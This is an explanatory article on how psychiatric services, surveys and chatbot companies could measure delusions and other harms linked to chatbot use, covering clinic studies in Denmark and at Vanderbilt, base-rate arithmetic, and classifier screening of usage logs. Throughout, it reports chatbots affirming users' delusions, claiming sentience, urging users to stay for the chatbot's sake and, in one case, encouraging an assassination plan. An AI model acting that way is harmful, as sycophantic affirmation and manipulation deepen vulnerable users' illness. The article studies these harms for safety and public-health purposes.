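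| Crisis line | Calls from relatives before anyone has seen a doctor | Diagnoses, and usually any chance of follow-up |

Early psychosis clinics are the best place to start. They often serve a defined area, so researchers can calculate a rate from a clinic's cases and the area's population. Emergency department records add people who are manic or who recover within days. Researchers can rarely count a crisis line call as more than a "possible" case, but a sudden rise in such calls could give the earliest warning.

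Some patients will go to non-psychiatric services. Aquilina's 13-year-old patient, for example, came to a general emergency department with signs of a possible physical illness. A network limited to psychiatric services might have counted her late or not at all.

Organisers should choose sites for the populations they serve, not because a site has already seen several cases. If 100 hospitals each expect two cases a year, one or two of them will see six or more by chance, and a study of those hospitals alone would greatly overstate the rate. This concern applies to the Tennessee study because, according to Psychiatric News, clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched its records after noticing more patients with delusions about AI.

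### The questions, and why every patient should get them

A standard interview could use these questions:

1. In the three months before your first symptoms, did you use an AI chatbot? Which ones, and by text or by voice?
2. For how many hours in a typical week, and how often late at night?
3. What did you mostly talk about?
4. Did the chatbot come to seem like a friend, a partner or a conscious being?
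5. Did it agree with the ideas that brought you here, or add to them? Did it ever disagree?
6. Did anything it wrote change an important belief or decision?
7. What happened when you went without it for a few days?
8. May we look at the conversations together?

Everyone answers the first two questions, and only people who used a chatbot answer the rest. Most of the list follows the "technological history" proposed by Au Yeung and colleagues. They want clinicians to ask about chatbots as routinely as about drugs and alcohol, and to record the answers in a fixed format so that others can tally them. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* covers similar ground under five headings: AI use, why, attachment, reality and risk, and effect on functioning.

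The fifth and eighth questions matter most for identifying delusion reinforcement. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, notes that some patients disclosed that they used a chatbot but not what they had told it. Asking only whether the chatbot caused the illness would miss contributions like the one described in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, where the clinicians judged that the chatbot was not the main cause but one of several factors that affected the patient's behaviour and engagement with treatment.

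Asking about chatbot use only when a patient's delusions involve technology can make chatbot involvement look more common than it is. Suppose a clinic has 200 new patients, of whom 120 had used a chatbot before falling ill and 12 had a delusion that it reinforced. If staff question only the 30 patients who bring up technology, they might find nine of the 12 and report that chatbots were involved in 30% of the cases they asked about, when the true figure for the clinic is 6%. They would also learn almost nothing about the 108 patients who used a chatbot without any sign of reinforcement, so they couldn't tell whether the 12 were unusually heavy users.

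Asking everyone also keeps the counts comparable over time. If staff question 10% of patients one year and 40% the next, the number of recorded cases will quadruple even if nothing else changes. Each site should therefore publish the share of patients it asked.

The answers will contain errors, and a patient who has lost insight may see nothing worth mentioning. Staff should ask a relative the same questions and ask the patient again after recovery. If the patient agrees, an account export or the phone's screen-time record is a better source for hours of use than memory.

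### The Central Denmark study

The psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region serve about 1.4 million people. Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the records of all 53,974 patients who had contact with these services between September 2022 and June 2025, which contained more than ten million notes. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings of both, which they got by asking ChatGPT (Petrova, 2026, *AI and mental health*).

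The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read every note separately and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged that the notes on 38 patients were compatible with harm from a chatbot:

- In 11 patients, the main problem was delusions.
- In six, it was suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Some of these patients had asked a chatbot about methods.
- In five, it was an eating disorder, for example when a patient used a chatbot to count calories obsessively.
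- The other 16 fell into smaller categories, including mania, obsessions, depression and anxiety. The researchers could not publish exact numbers for categories with fewer than five patients, because someone might have identified them.

The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness, and 20 who used them for practical tasks.

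The threshold for harm was low, since a note only had to suggest that the chatbot might have contributed to the patient's symptoms. For some of the 11 patients with delusions, the chatbot may have been only the subject of the delusion, so the 11 may not all meet the case definition.

The more serious problem is how much the notes leave out. Only 0.23% of the patients had a note that mentioned a chatbot. Estimates of how many people use chatbots for their mental health range from about 25% to 50%, according to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of patients at a German psychotherapy clinic. Those estimates come from surveys of the public or of chatbot users, and hardly anyone has measured use among patients. If 25% of the Danish patients, about 13,500 people, had used chatbots this way, the notes would mention fewer than one in 100 of them. The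 real number was probably lower, because much of the study period came before chatbots were so popular, but even if it was a tenth of that, the notes would have missed nine in ten of these users.

Østergaard calls the 38 patients "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*. The notes very likely missed cases, since staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and the search left out other products' names. But they must also have missed much harmless use, which clinicians have less reason to write down. The proportion of harmful cases among the 126 patients (30%) therefore cannot be applied to everyone who used a chatbot. Østergaard also thinks the rise in such notes over time came partly from greater awareness among staff. The researchers stress that they have not shown a causal link.

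### The Vanderbilt study

Bergson and colleagues searched more widely at Vanderbilt, using terms such as "AI" as well as "ChatGPT". According to their preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, they discarded records that were not about AI or did not have psychosis as part of the primary diagnosis, and three raters read the notes. The published version covers December 2022 to mid-April 2026. Лищук (2026) reports in *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые*, on the science site N+1, that the researchers narrowed more than 578,000 visits by 215,712 patients to 187 visits by 73 patients. Those 73 patients were aged 17 to 81, with a median age of 32.

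Chatbots had made psychosis worse in 28 patients, a group the researchers called "AI psychosis". These patients were 0.013% of all the patients, or about one in 7,700. That total includes everyone who received mental health care for any reason, so the share among patients with psychosis must be higher.

The researchers took the four roles they assigned to the chatbot from a classification by John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist, and two colleagues, which Torous explains in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?*. The chatbot was a "catalyst" for the three patients with no history of psychosis, an "amplifier" for the 18 who already had symptoms, and the "object" of the delusion for six. Accounts of the study differ on whether there was also a "coauthor" case. Лищук counts one, for a total of 28. As an example of a coauthor, Torous cites the case of a British teenager who broke into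 the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021, intending to kill the Queen. Court records showed that a chatbot had encouraged the plan.

The main finding concerns first episodes:

| Group | Patients | In a first episode | Compared with AI psychosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI psychosis | 28 | 17 (61%) | – |
| Delusions about AI, no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) | *p* = 0.03 |
| Neutral use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) | *p* = 0.006 |

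Only 11 of the 28 patients had had an earlier episode, so at least seven of the 18 "amplifier" patients were in their first. Torous reserves the amplifier role for people with a documented history of psychosis or delusions, so the Vanderbilt raters seem to have applied it more broadly. The first-episode patients' symptoms had apparently begun before the chatbot made them worse, but the illness was still new. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, thinks people are most vulnerable at this stage. She told Psychiatric News that they are confused by what is happening to them and "hungry for answers".

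The patients with delusions about AI but no recorded use make a useful comparison group, because people can have delusions about a technology without using it, as they have long had about radio and television. But some of these patients may have used chatbots without staff recording it. Staff usually take a long history from a young person in a first episode, but they may not ask someone with 20 years of schizophrenia and a familiar delusion about AI whether he talks to ChatGPT every night. If he does, the researchers would have wrongly put him in the comparison group. Enough such errors could create the whole difference in first episodes between the groups. The AI psychosis group was also younger than the others, and younger people are more likely both to use chatbots and to be in a first episode.

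The two groups did not differ significantly in past psychiatric admissions, prescriptions or suicide attempts. With so few patients, this result rules out only large differences.

Clinics and voluntary reports also seem to find different people. According to *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, 5.9% of the accounts collected by the Human Line Project mentioned earlier psychosis, whereas 39% of the Vanderbilt patients had had an earlier episode. The gap is partly because the project's form for relatives did not ask about earlier diagnoses. People who already know they have a psychotic illness may also have less reason to blame a chatbot and fill in a form.

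### Did cases rise because of GPT-4o?

Of the 28 cases, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers linked this timing to the model's documented sycophancy. About 57% of the study period fell after the release, so if the rate had been constant, we would expect about 16 cases after it, and the chance of 24 or more would be about one in 800. The daily rate of recorded cases was about 4.5 times as high after the release as before it.

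But far more people were using chatbots by then. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023, by OpenAI's count, and 500 million in April 2025, the midpoint of the period after the release. If we take 100 million as typical of the earlier period and 500 million as typical of the later one, and assume that each user's risk never changed, the expected share of cases after the release is

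(702 days × 500) / (702 days × 500 + 529 days × 100) ≈ 87%

That is 24 of 28, which matches what the researchers found. The user numbers are worldwide and may not match the growth among Vanderbilt's patients, and clinicians probably also became more likely to write about chatbots. GPT-4o may still have been more harmful than earlier models, but the timing of these 28 cases is not evidence that it was. Comparing the weeks just before and after a release would greatly reduce the effect of growth in use.

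### Estimating how many cases a search misses

A clinic that introduces standard questions can also measure how well a search of its notes would have worked. Suppose the questions identify 40 cases, a separate search of the notes identifies 12, and ten patients are on both lists. The search found ten of the 40 patients identified by the questions, or 25%. If it is equally good at finding the cases that the questions missed, then its 12 cases are 25% of the total, and the total is about 48:

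total ≈ (40 × 12) / 10 = 48

Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. It assumes that appearing on one list does not make a patient more likely to appear on the other. This assumption usually fails in a clinic, because a clinician who asks about chatbots also writes the answer in the patient's notes. The lists then overlap too much, which makes the estimated total too low. Researchers can reduce this problem by searching only the notes written before the standard interview.

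### Linked health databases

Some countries can link a person's hospital records, prescriptions and cause of death through a single identity number. The linked records can cover nearly everyone, including people who never visit a sentinel site, and they don't rely on clinicians remembering to ask a question. But, like the records in the FDA's Sentinel System, they contain no information on chatbot use.

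Researchers could add that information with users' consent. Volunteers would let the chatbot company send their usage band to an independent body, which would match it to their health records and publish only totals. If 27 in every 100,000 people have a first episode each year, researchers would have to follow about 37,000 people from the top 1% by weekly hours for a year to expect ten cases. A random sample of users would have to include 3.7 million people to contain that many from the top 1%. The company should therefore invite heavy users separately, though people who are becoming paranoid may be the least likely to agree.

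### How many cases to expect anyway

The figure of 27 is rounded from *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma et al., 2019), which pooled studies from many countries and estimated an average of 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people a year (95% confidence interval 22.0 to 31.7). Researchers can multiply this background rate by the number of users to get the expected number of cases, then compare that with the number observed.

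The table below applies this to a chatbot with 100 million users, where use doubles the risk of a first episode for the top 1% by weekly hours and leaves everyone else's risk unchanged:

| | All users | Top 1% by weekly hours |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected first episodes a year | 27,000 | 270 |
| Observed first episodes a year | 27,270 | 540 |
| Observed ÷ expected | 1.01 | 2.0 |
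| 95% interval for chance | 0.998 to 1.02 | 1.8 to 2.2 |

Across all users, the 270 extra cases could be due to chance. They are also far smaller than the uncertainty in the background rate, since the expected number of cases could be anywhere from 22,000 to 31,700. Among the top 1% of users, the same 270 cases double the total.

The expected number has to account for the makeup of the heavy-user group. If heavy users are mostly young, the general rate is too low for them. The usual correction is to multiply the number of people in each age group by that group's own rate and add the results. Suppose 600,000 of the million heavy users are under 30, with a background rate of 50 per 100,000, and the other 400,000 have a rate of 15 per 100,000. The expected number is then 300 + 60 = 360, and the ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.5. Sex, drug use and earlier mental illness need similar corrections, as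 far as the data allow.

Even a corrected ratio would not show that the chatbot caused the extra cases. In Buck and Maheux's survey of young Americans, people who used AI several times a day were 1.8 times as likely as the rest to have elevated scores for psychosis risk. If that difference existed before they began using AI, and if rates of actual psychosis differed by the same factor, it could by itself produce a ratio of about 1.8.

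A single clinic will see too few heavy users to calculate a useful ratio. If a clinic's area contains 400,000 chatbot users, the top 1% by weekly hours is 4,000 people, who would have about one first episode a year between them at the background rate. Ten such clinics would together see about 11. The chance of seeing 17 or more in a year would be less than 5% at the background rate, but about 87% if heavy use doubled the risk. Ten clinics could therefore be enough to detect a doubling, provided that staff ask every patient about their weekly hours and the company publishes the number of hours at which the top 1% begins.

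### The base-rate objection

Sceptics argue that any product with as many users as ChatGPT will have many who become psychotic. If its 900 million weekly users developed psychosis at the average rate, about 243,000 would have a first episode each year, or more than 650 a day. Many of them would talk to ChatGPT about their delusions because they talk to it about everything else. Journalists could therefore find a new and distressing case every day even if chatbots were harmless.

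Another version of the argument starts with people who are already ill. Roughly 12 to 18 million people worldwide have schizophrenia or bipolar disorder with religious delusions, so a billion weekly chatbot users would include up to about 2.25 million of them. If 10,000 users believed that a chatbot was God, that would be fewer than one in 200 of this group, which would hardly be surprising. But the 10,000 is a guess based on how often the press had reported such beliefs. Nobody has counted how many of the 2.25 million have had a chatbot affirm their delusions, and the number might be much higher than 10,000.

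The objection is right that many individual cases are not proof of harm. But it does not show that chatbots are harmless, because the 650 daily cases would occur whether or not heavy use doubled the risk. Only a comparison between bands can show whether it does.

It also does not rule out that a chatbot could make an illness begin sooner or become more severe in someone who would have fallen ill anyway. In *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, López González describes a young woman who was short of sleep and had lost her brother three years earlier. She hoped a chatbot could digitally bring him back, and it assured her that she was not crazy. Grief and sleeplessness might have been enough to make her ill at some point, but without the chatbot she might not have become ill that week, or as severely.

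Annual counts are poor at detecting such a shift. If heavy chatbot use brought every first episode among the same million people forward by six months, the first year would have 405 cases instead of 270, because it would include 18 months' worth. After that the count would return to 270 a year, and a study that started in the second year would find nothing unusual, although everyone affected had lost six months of health. First-episode counts also leave out people whose existing illness got worse, including the 11 Vanderbilt patients with an earlier episode. For these patients, researchers would need to compare relapse rates.

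### The wave that did not come

Torous, who treats psychosis, told the Harvard Gazette that he expected a wave of patients when he read about "AI psychosis" in the news, but it never came. He says psychiatrists generally agree that people are not coming to hospital saying that AI caused their illness. He thinks AI is very rarely a catalyst, and the three catalyst cases at Vanderbilt fit that view.

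By contrast, Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, counted a dozen patients in one year whose illness was severe enough for hospital care and in whom AI had "played a significant role", according to WIRED's *AI Psychosis Is Rarely Psychosis at All*. The two accounts can both be accurate, since Sakata practises in a city where many people work on AI, and neither psychiatrist reports having asked every patient about AI use. Sakata's count is also hard to interpret without knowing how many patients he saw that year.

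Torous's observation that there has been no wave of patients is good evidence against a large effect on users in general, but little evidence against a harm concentrated among the heaviest users. At a clinic that sees 100 first episodes a year, a 50% increase in everyone's risk would bring 50 more patients, which Torous and his colleagues would surely notice. If the risk doubled only in the top 1% of users by weekly hours, the clinic would see about one more patient a year, which nobody would notice. The fact that patients do not blame AI is even weaker evidence, since many of them will have lost insight.

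Torous thinks some patterns of use are risky, such as conversations of thousands of messages, a belief that the chatbot is sentient and perhaps the use of voice instead of text. He would like clinicians to ask what role the chatbot played rather than whether a patient has "AI psychosis". A standard interview would let them do this.

### Asking people about people they know

Surveys can reach people who never see a psychiatrist. Few respondents will have experienced a rare harm themselves, so some surveys ask whether anyone they know has. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander asked his readers this kind of question in 2025 for *In Search of AI Psychosis*. He estimated that AI psychosis affects between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 people a year, depending on how strictly one defines it.

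The arithmetic behind such surveys is simple:

rate = cases reported / (number of respondents × people each respondent knows)

If 4,000 respondents each know 150 people well enough to hear about a breakdown, the survey covers 600,000 acquaintances. A rate of one in 10,000 would produce 60 reports, and one in 100,000 would produce six. Such a survey is an efficient way to look for something rare, but the number of acquaintances is usually a guess. If respondents know only 75 people this well, the true rate is twice the estimate.

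The survey can also pick up false cases. If one respondent in 500 applies the term "AI psychosis" to a friend who is merely obsessed with ChatGPT, that adds eight false reports, which would make little difference to a count of 60 but would more than double a count of six. Readers of a blog that often discusses AI probably know more heavy users than most people do, and readers who know of a case may be more likely to answer. The survey can miss real cases too, because families may hide a psychotic episode, and friends who hear about it may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

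The survey may be especially likely to miss heavy users. A person appears in the survey only through people who know them, so someone who has withdrawn from all but 30 acquaintances is a fifth as likely to appear as someone with 150. If the most isolated people are also the most affected, the survey will underestimate both the total harm and how concentrated it is.

Surveys can reduce these errors by asking how many of the respondent's acquaintances had a first episode of psychosis in the past year, and in how many of those cases a chatbot had affirmed the person's beliefs. Dividing the second number by the first avoids having to guess how many people each respondent knows. The first number also provides a check, because 600,000 acquaintances should have about 160 first episodes a year. If respondents report only 40, they don't hear about most of the psychosis around them, and the survey's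 estimate for chatbots is probably also too low.

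## Finding cases in usage logs

Chatbot companies have dated records of what the user and the chatbot wrote while a belief was forming, which clinics and surveys lack. When some ChatGPT users began losing touch with reality, OpenAI did not at first search its records for such cases. Its investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

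### How a company screens its logs

Nobody could read all of these logs, so companies use classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. Typically, a small classifier first discards clearly irrelevant conversations, such as requests for code. A larger language model then uses written definitions to give each remaining conversation a score or severity grade. Staff may review some of the highest-scoring conversations.

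The company has to choose a threshold score for flagging items. A higher threshold usually improves precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, but reduces recall, the share of real cases that are flagged.

Human review is the limiting step. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, the company sends conversations in which a user is planning to hurt someone else to a small team that can ban accounts. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages.

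### Messages, conversations and users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known estimate from usage logs. In a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users and 0.01% of its messages showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% was roughly 560,000 people.

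The percentages differ because one flagged message is enough to count a user, while all of that user's ordinary messages still count towards the message total. If both figures cover the same week, then

flagged messages per flagged user = (0.01% × all messages) / (0.07% × all users) = average messages per user / 7

If the average user sends 35 messages a week, flagged users have an average of five flagged messages each. They might all have about five, or most might have one and a few might have hundreds. The two percentages are consistent with both, so they cannot show whether the signs are concentrated among heavy users.

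False alarms also affect the two rates differently. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000. This adds 0.001 percentage points to the message rate, a tenth of OpenAI's figure for messages. But a user who sends 35 messages has 35 chances of a false alarm, so the user rate rises by about 0.035 points, half of OpenAI's figure for users.

The same error can make heavy use look dangerous. Someone who sends 20 messages a week has a 0.02% chance of being wrongly flagged, while someone who sends 2,000 has a 2% chance. If 0.07% of both groups were really ill and the classifier caught all of them, it would flag about 2.07% of heavy users and 0.09% of light users. Heavy users would appear about 23 times as likely to be ill, even though both groups had the same risk. A company that compares levels of use therefore has to measure the classifier's error rate separately at each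 level.

OpenAI called its figures an initial analysis and warned that they might change materially. It said such conversations are so rare that small differences in method can greatly change the result, and that it has to accept some false alarms to get useful recall. It did not publish its precision or recall. The 0.07% also includes people who were ill before they used ChatGPT and people who got good replies from it.

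We also can't compare OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.07% with the annual rate of about 27 first episodes of psychosis per 100,000 people, because we don't know how many of the same users show signs each week. The share of users who show signs over a year could be anywhere from 0.07%, if they are the same people every week, to about 3.6%, if they are different people each week. As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer estimate.

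### Anthropic's 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, counted conversations instead, analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model screened out irrelevant or malicious conversations, and a larger one graded the rest for "reality distortion potential", the potential to give the user false beliefs. It graded a conversation as severe if Claude confirmed a delusional belief or fabricated information.

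The researchers found severe potential in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. In some, Claude responded to claims of surveillance or divine identity with words like "CONFIRMED". In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief. They also checked for these signs in conversations with moderate potential, so 0.048 divided by 0.076 is not the share of severe conversations that changed a belief.

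The similarity between Sharma and colleagues' 0.076% and OpenAI's 0.07% is a coincidence, and one figure doesn't confirm the other because they measure different things. OpenAI counted users who showed signs of illness, regardless of how ChatGPT replied. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude's replies could mislead someone, whether or not that person was ill.

The accuracy checks don't rule out large errors in the measured rate of severe conversations. More than 95% of the larger model's grades were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but this counts a conversation as a success even if a human called it moderate and the model called it severe. Suppose that 0.05% of conversations are severe and 0.5% are moderate. If the model grades 5% of the moderate ones as severe, the measured severe rate rises by half, to 0.075%. The screening model also missed about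 a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe problems, which would lower the measured rate. The researchers warn against treating their figures as precise.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe reality distortion potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. People who rate conversations may not be typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more sceptical reply. Still, a company that searched for harm only among unhappy users would probably miss much of it.

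Problems also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. Two new Claude models were released around then, but the researchers could not separate the models' effect from changes in who used Claude, who rated it and how much they confided in it.

A rate per conversation cannot show how harm is distributed among people. The 1,140 severe conversations could belong to 1,140 people with one each or to 57 people with 20 each. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation in isolation, partly to protect privacy, so they could not tell these patterns apart. The 19 people Moore and colleagues studied, who had all experienced delusions while using chatbots, had 4,761 conversations, or about 250 each. A count of conversations could therefore include the same person hundreds of times, or only once if they kept a month of chat in a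 single thread.

The rate also depends on what everyone else uses the chatbot for. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations and carried little risk. If the number of coding conversations doubled and nothing else changed, the severe rate would fall from 0.076% to about 0.054%, even though no fewer people would be at risk.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose that a million users include 700 true cases (0.07%), and that a classifier judges each user as a whole. Its recall is 90% and its specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it correctly leaves unflagged, is 99%:

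| | Cases | Not cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 630 | 9,993 | 10,623 |
| Not flagged | 70 | 989,307 | 989,377 |
| Total | 700 | 999,300 | 1,000,000 |

Only 630 of the 10,623 flags are correct, a precision of about 6%. The raw flag rate is 1.06%, about 15 times the true rate. If a company with 900 million users ran this classifier, it would get about 9.6 million flags. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 40,000 people a 40-hour week.

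If the company knows its classifier's error rates, it can correct the raw rate, which is made up of true and false flags:

raw rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

With the figures above, this is 0.000623 / 0.89, or 0.07%.

The correction works only if the company knows the specificity almost exactly. The same raw rate implies 138 cases instead of 700 if the specificity is really 98.95%, and about 1,260 if it is 99.05%. To measure specificity to within 0.05 percentage points, researchers would have to check about 150,000 people without the condition.

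If OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% is the raw share of users flagged, the system wrongly flags at most about seven users in 10,000, a specificity of at least 99.93%. If OpenAI corrected the figure for detection errors, the result depends on error rates that the company has not published.

The results are much better for heavy users if cases are concentrated among them. Suppose the top 1% by weekly hours, 10,000 people, include 200 of the 700 cases. The classifier flags 180 of the 200, along with 98 of the other 9,800 people, so about 65% of the people it flags are real cases. The raw rate is 2.78% and the corrected rate is 2%. An error of 0.05 percentage points in specificity changes the estimate by only about six cases.

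But both the 200 cases and the equal specificity are assumptions. Heavy users write more, so the classifier has more chances to flag them wrongly. If specificity in this band were 95%, the classifier would produce 490 false flags, and only 27% of its flags would be correct. A company that screened only this band would also miss the 500 cases outside it.

### A sampling plan

Clinicians can replace these assumptions with measurements by reviewing a sample of users. A simple random sample would waste most of their time, because they would find an average of 3.5 cases in 5,000 users, with only one of them among the 50 or so heavy users.

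It is better to divide users into groups by band and by flag, then review a different fraction of each. To estimate the total number of cases in a group, multiply the cases found by that group's weight:

weight = users in the group / users reviewed

Here is one way to spend 5,000 reviews, continuing the example:

| Group | Users | Reviewed | Weight | Cases expected in the sample | Estimated total |
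|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1%, flagged | 278 | 278 | 1 | 180 | 180 |
| Top 1%, not flagged | 9,722 | 1,722 | 5.6 | 3.5 | 20 |
| Everyone else, flagged | 10,345 | 2,000 | 5.2 | 87 | 450 |
| Everyone else, not flagged | 979,655 | 1,000 | 980 | 0.05 | 50 |

The reviewers deliberately looked where cases are common, so without the weights they would report that 5.4% of users were cases. Weighting corrects for this and gives an expected total of 700 cases.

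The plan gives a good estimate for heavy users, nearly always between 180 and 220 cases, but a weak one for the last group. The reviewers will almost certainly find no cases in that group, yet by the rule of three, that result is consistent with as many as 2,900 cases among the 980,000 people. If they find one case, it will add 980 to the estimate.

To estimate the total for all users as precisely as possible, the standard rule is to review each group in proportion to

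users in the group × √[*p*(1 − *p*)]

where *p* is the share of the group who are cases. Here that would put about 72% of the reviews in the last group. The plan above uses only 20% there, because its main purpose is to measure risk among heavy users. A company that wants both could first sort the unflagged users by classifier score and review more of those just below the threshold, where most of the missed cases are likely to be. Cases that first come to light in a clinic or a voluntary report offer another check, since the company can look up whether its classifier had flagged them.

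Reviewers should not know which users the classifier flagged or who is in the top 1%, since either fact could influence a borderline judgement. Two clinicians should read each log, because clinicians often disagree. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether ChatGPT's replies to sensitive messages were acceptable, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

Under the case definition used here, a log alone can support a "probable" case at best, and only if the user rejects contrary evidence in writing. A "confirmed" case requires a clinician to have assessed the person.

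### Why single messages are not enough

Moore and colleagues show what a classifier can and cannot find in 19 logs, containing 391,562 messages, from people known to have been affected. They defined 28 features, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. A language model read each message with the three before it and scored how well each feature fitted, from 0 to 10. For most features, a score of 7 or more counted as present.

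The model flagged 15.5% of users' messages for delusional thinking and 21.2% of chatbots' messages for misrepresenting the chatbot as sentient. So a randomly chosen user message from these logs would show no delusion about 85% of the time, even though everyone in the study had been through a delusional episode.

The model's accuracy varied widely. In a sample of 560 judgements, it agreed with the human majority 77.9% of the time (κ = 0.57), and agreement among the humans was only slightly higher (κ = 0.61). When two researchers read every message flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, they found that 69 of the 81 suicidal flags (85%) and 82 of the 133 violent flags (62%) were correct. They did not read all the unflagged messages, so the model's recall is unknown.

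The researchers advise against using their 28 features to separate delusional users from others, because they had no comparison group and many of the features also occur in harmless conversations. They recommend the tool only for broad statistics or as a filter before human review.

The meaning of a message can depend on its context. "They are watching me through the television" could be a symptom, a line of dialogue or a description of what someone's brother believes. Moore and colleagues needed several rounds of revision to help their model distinguish role-play from sincere statements, and they still found errors. But ignoring all fiction would have missed the start of one case, in which a participant began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters.

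### Following users over time

Morrin and colleagues argue that safety tests should judge the whole course of a dialogue. Many multi-turn tests stop after about five turns, while some harmful spirals last hundreds of exchanges. Morrin and colleagues suggest tracking how certain the user sounds, whether the chatbot challenges contradictions, and how many turns pass before the first warning sign. Researchers could also apply most of these measures to real logs.

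Two invented users show what a simple count would miss:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A: flagged messages | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| User A: hours of use | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| User B: flagged messages | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| User B: hours of use | 6 | 11 | 24 | 41 |

Users A and B each have 12 flagged messages in the month. User A is a novelist whose flags came from writing one scene about a paranoid character. User B's flags and hours of use are rising, which deserves attention whatever the cause. Developing mania could produce the same pattern even if the chatbot did not contribute to it.

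Sharma and colleagues found some evidence of escalation in real use. In most groups of conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, the problem worsened as the conversation continued. Conversations in which users asked Claude for moral verdicts mostly stayed at the same level.

Akpinar and colleagues at Microsoft studied how warning signs cluster. Their detectors look for eight risky behaviours, including claiming emotions and asking the user to stay for the chatbot's own sake. In the best version, a low-compute classifier selects suspicious replies and a language model makes the final decision. This version achieved 86% precision and 76% recall on test replies that humans had labelled. The researchers chose those replies to include many risky ones, so precision could be much lower in ordinary traffic. Precision was about 76% on conversations with Replika, where role-play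 was common.

They then applied the detectors to 705 conversations from *DelusionEval* (2026), a chatbot test built from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals. When a reply showed a risky behaviour, the next reply was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as the average reply to show the same behaviour.

Risky replies can cluster in this way even if no reply influences the next. Suppose that half the replies in a fifth of conversations are risky, at random, and none are in the rest. The overall rate is 10%, but after one risky reply the chance that the next is risky is 50%. Because of this clustering, ten flags in one conversation are much weaker evidence than flags in ten separate conversations. To test for escalation, researchers would have to compare early and late replies within the same conversation.

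A user's history may also be spread over many conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT can use them in later conversations when there is a serious safety concern. In tests where the risk became clear only across several conversations, the rate of safe replies improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

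The summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so they would not track a user's growing belief that he has been chosen to save the world. OpenAI keeps them for a limited, unspecified time, which protects privacy, but a delusion can take months to develop. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* reports a median of 12 months of chatbot use among the 64 accounts that gave a length. The summaries can also contain errors, which could carry over from one conversation to the next. They averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's evaluations.

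### A risky reply is not a harmed user

Replies alone don't reliably show whether a chatbot is harming a user. A chatbot can tell a sceptical user that he is a prophet without harming him, and it can reply politely and sensibly for 14 hours to someone who has stopped sleeping. Morrin and colleagues list compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people as harms that can occur without any overtly unsafe reply. They add that people in very different mental states may write similar words, and that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least.

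Replies can therefore improve without reducing the number of harmed users. OpenAI estimated that an update in October 2025 reduced unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. Suppose 1,000 users had each been receiving 20 replies a week that affirmed a delusion. A 65% reduction could mean that 650 users no longer receive any, or that all 1,000 still receive seven a week. Both are improvements, but only a count of affected users would show which had happened.

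Laboratory scores are an even less direct measure of how many people are harmed. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable replies on a mental health test rose from 27% to 93% after the same update. OpenAI built the test from cases its earlier models handled badly, and states that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

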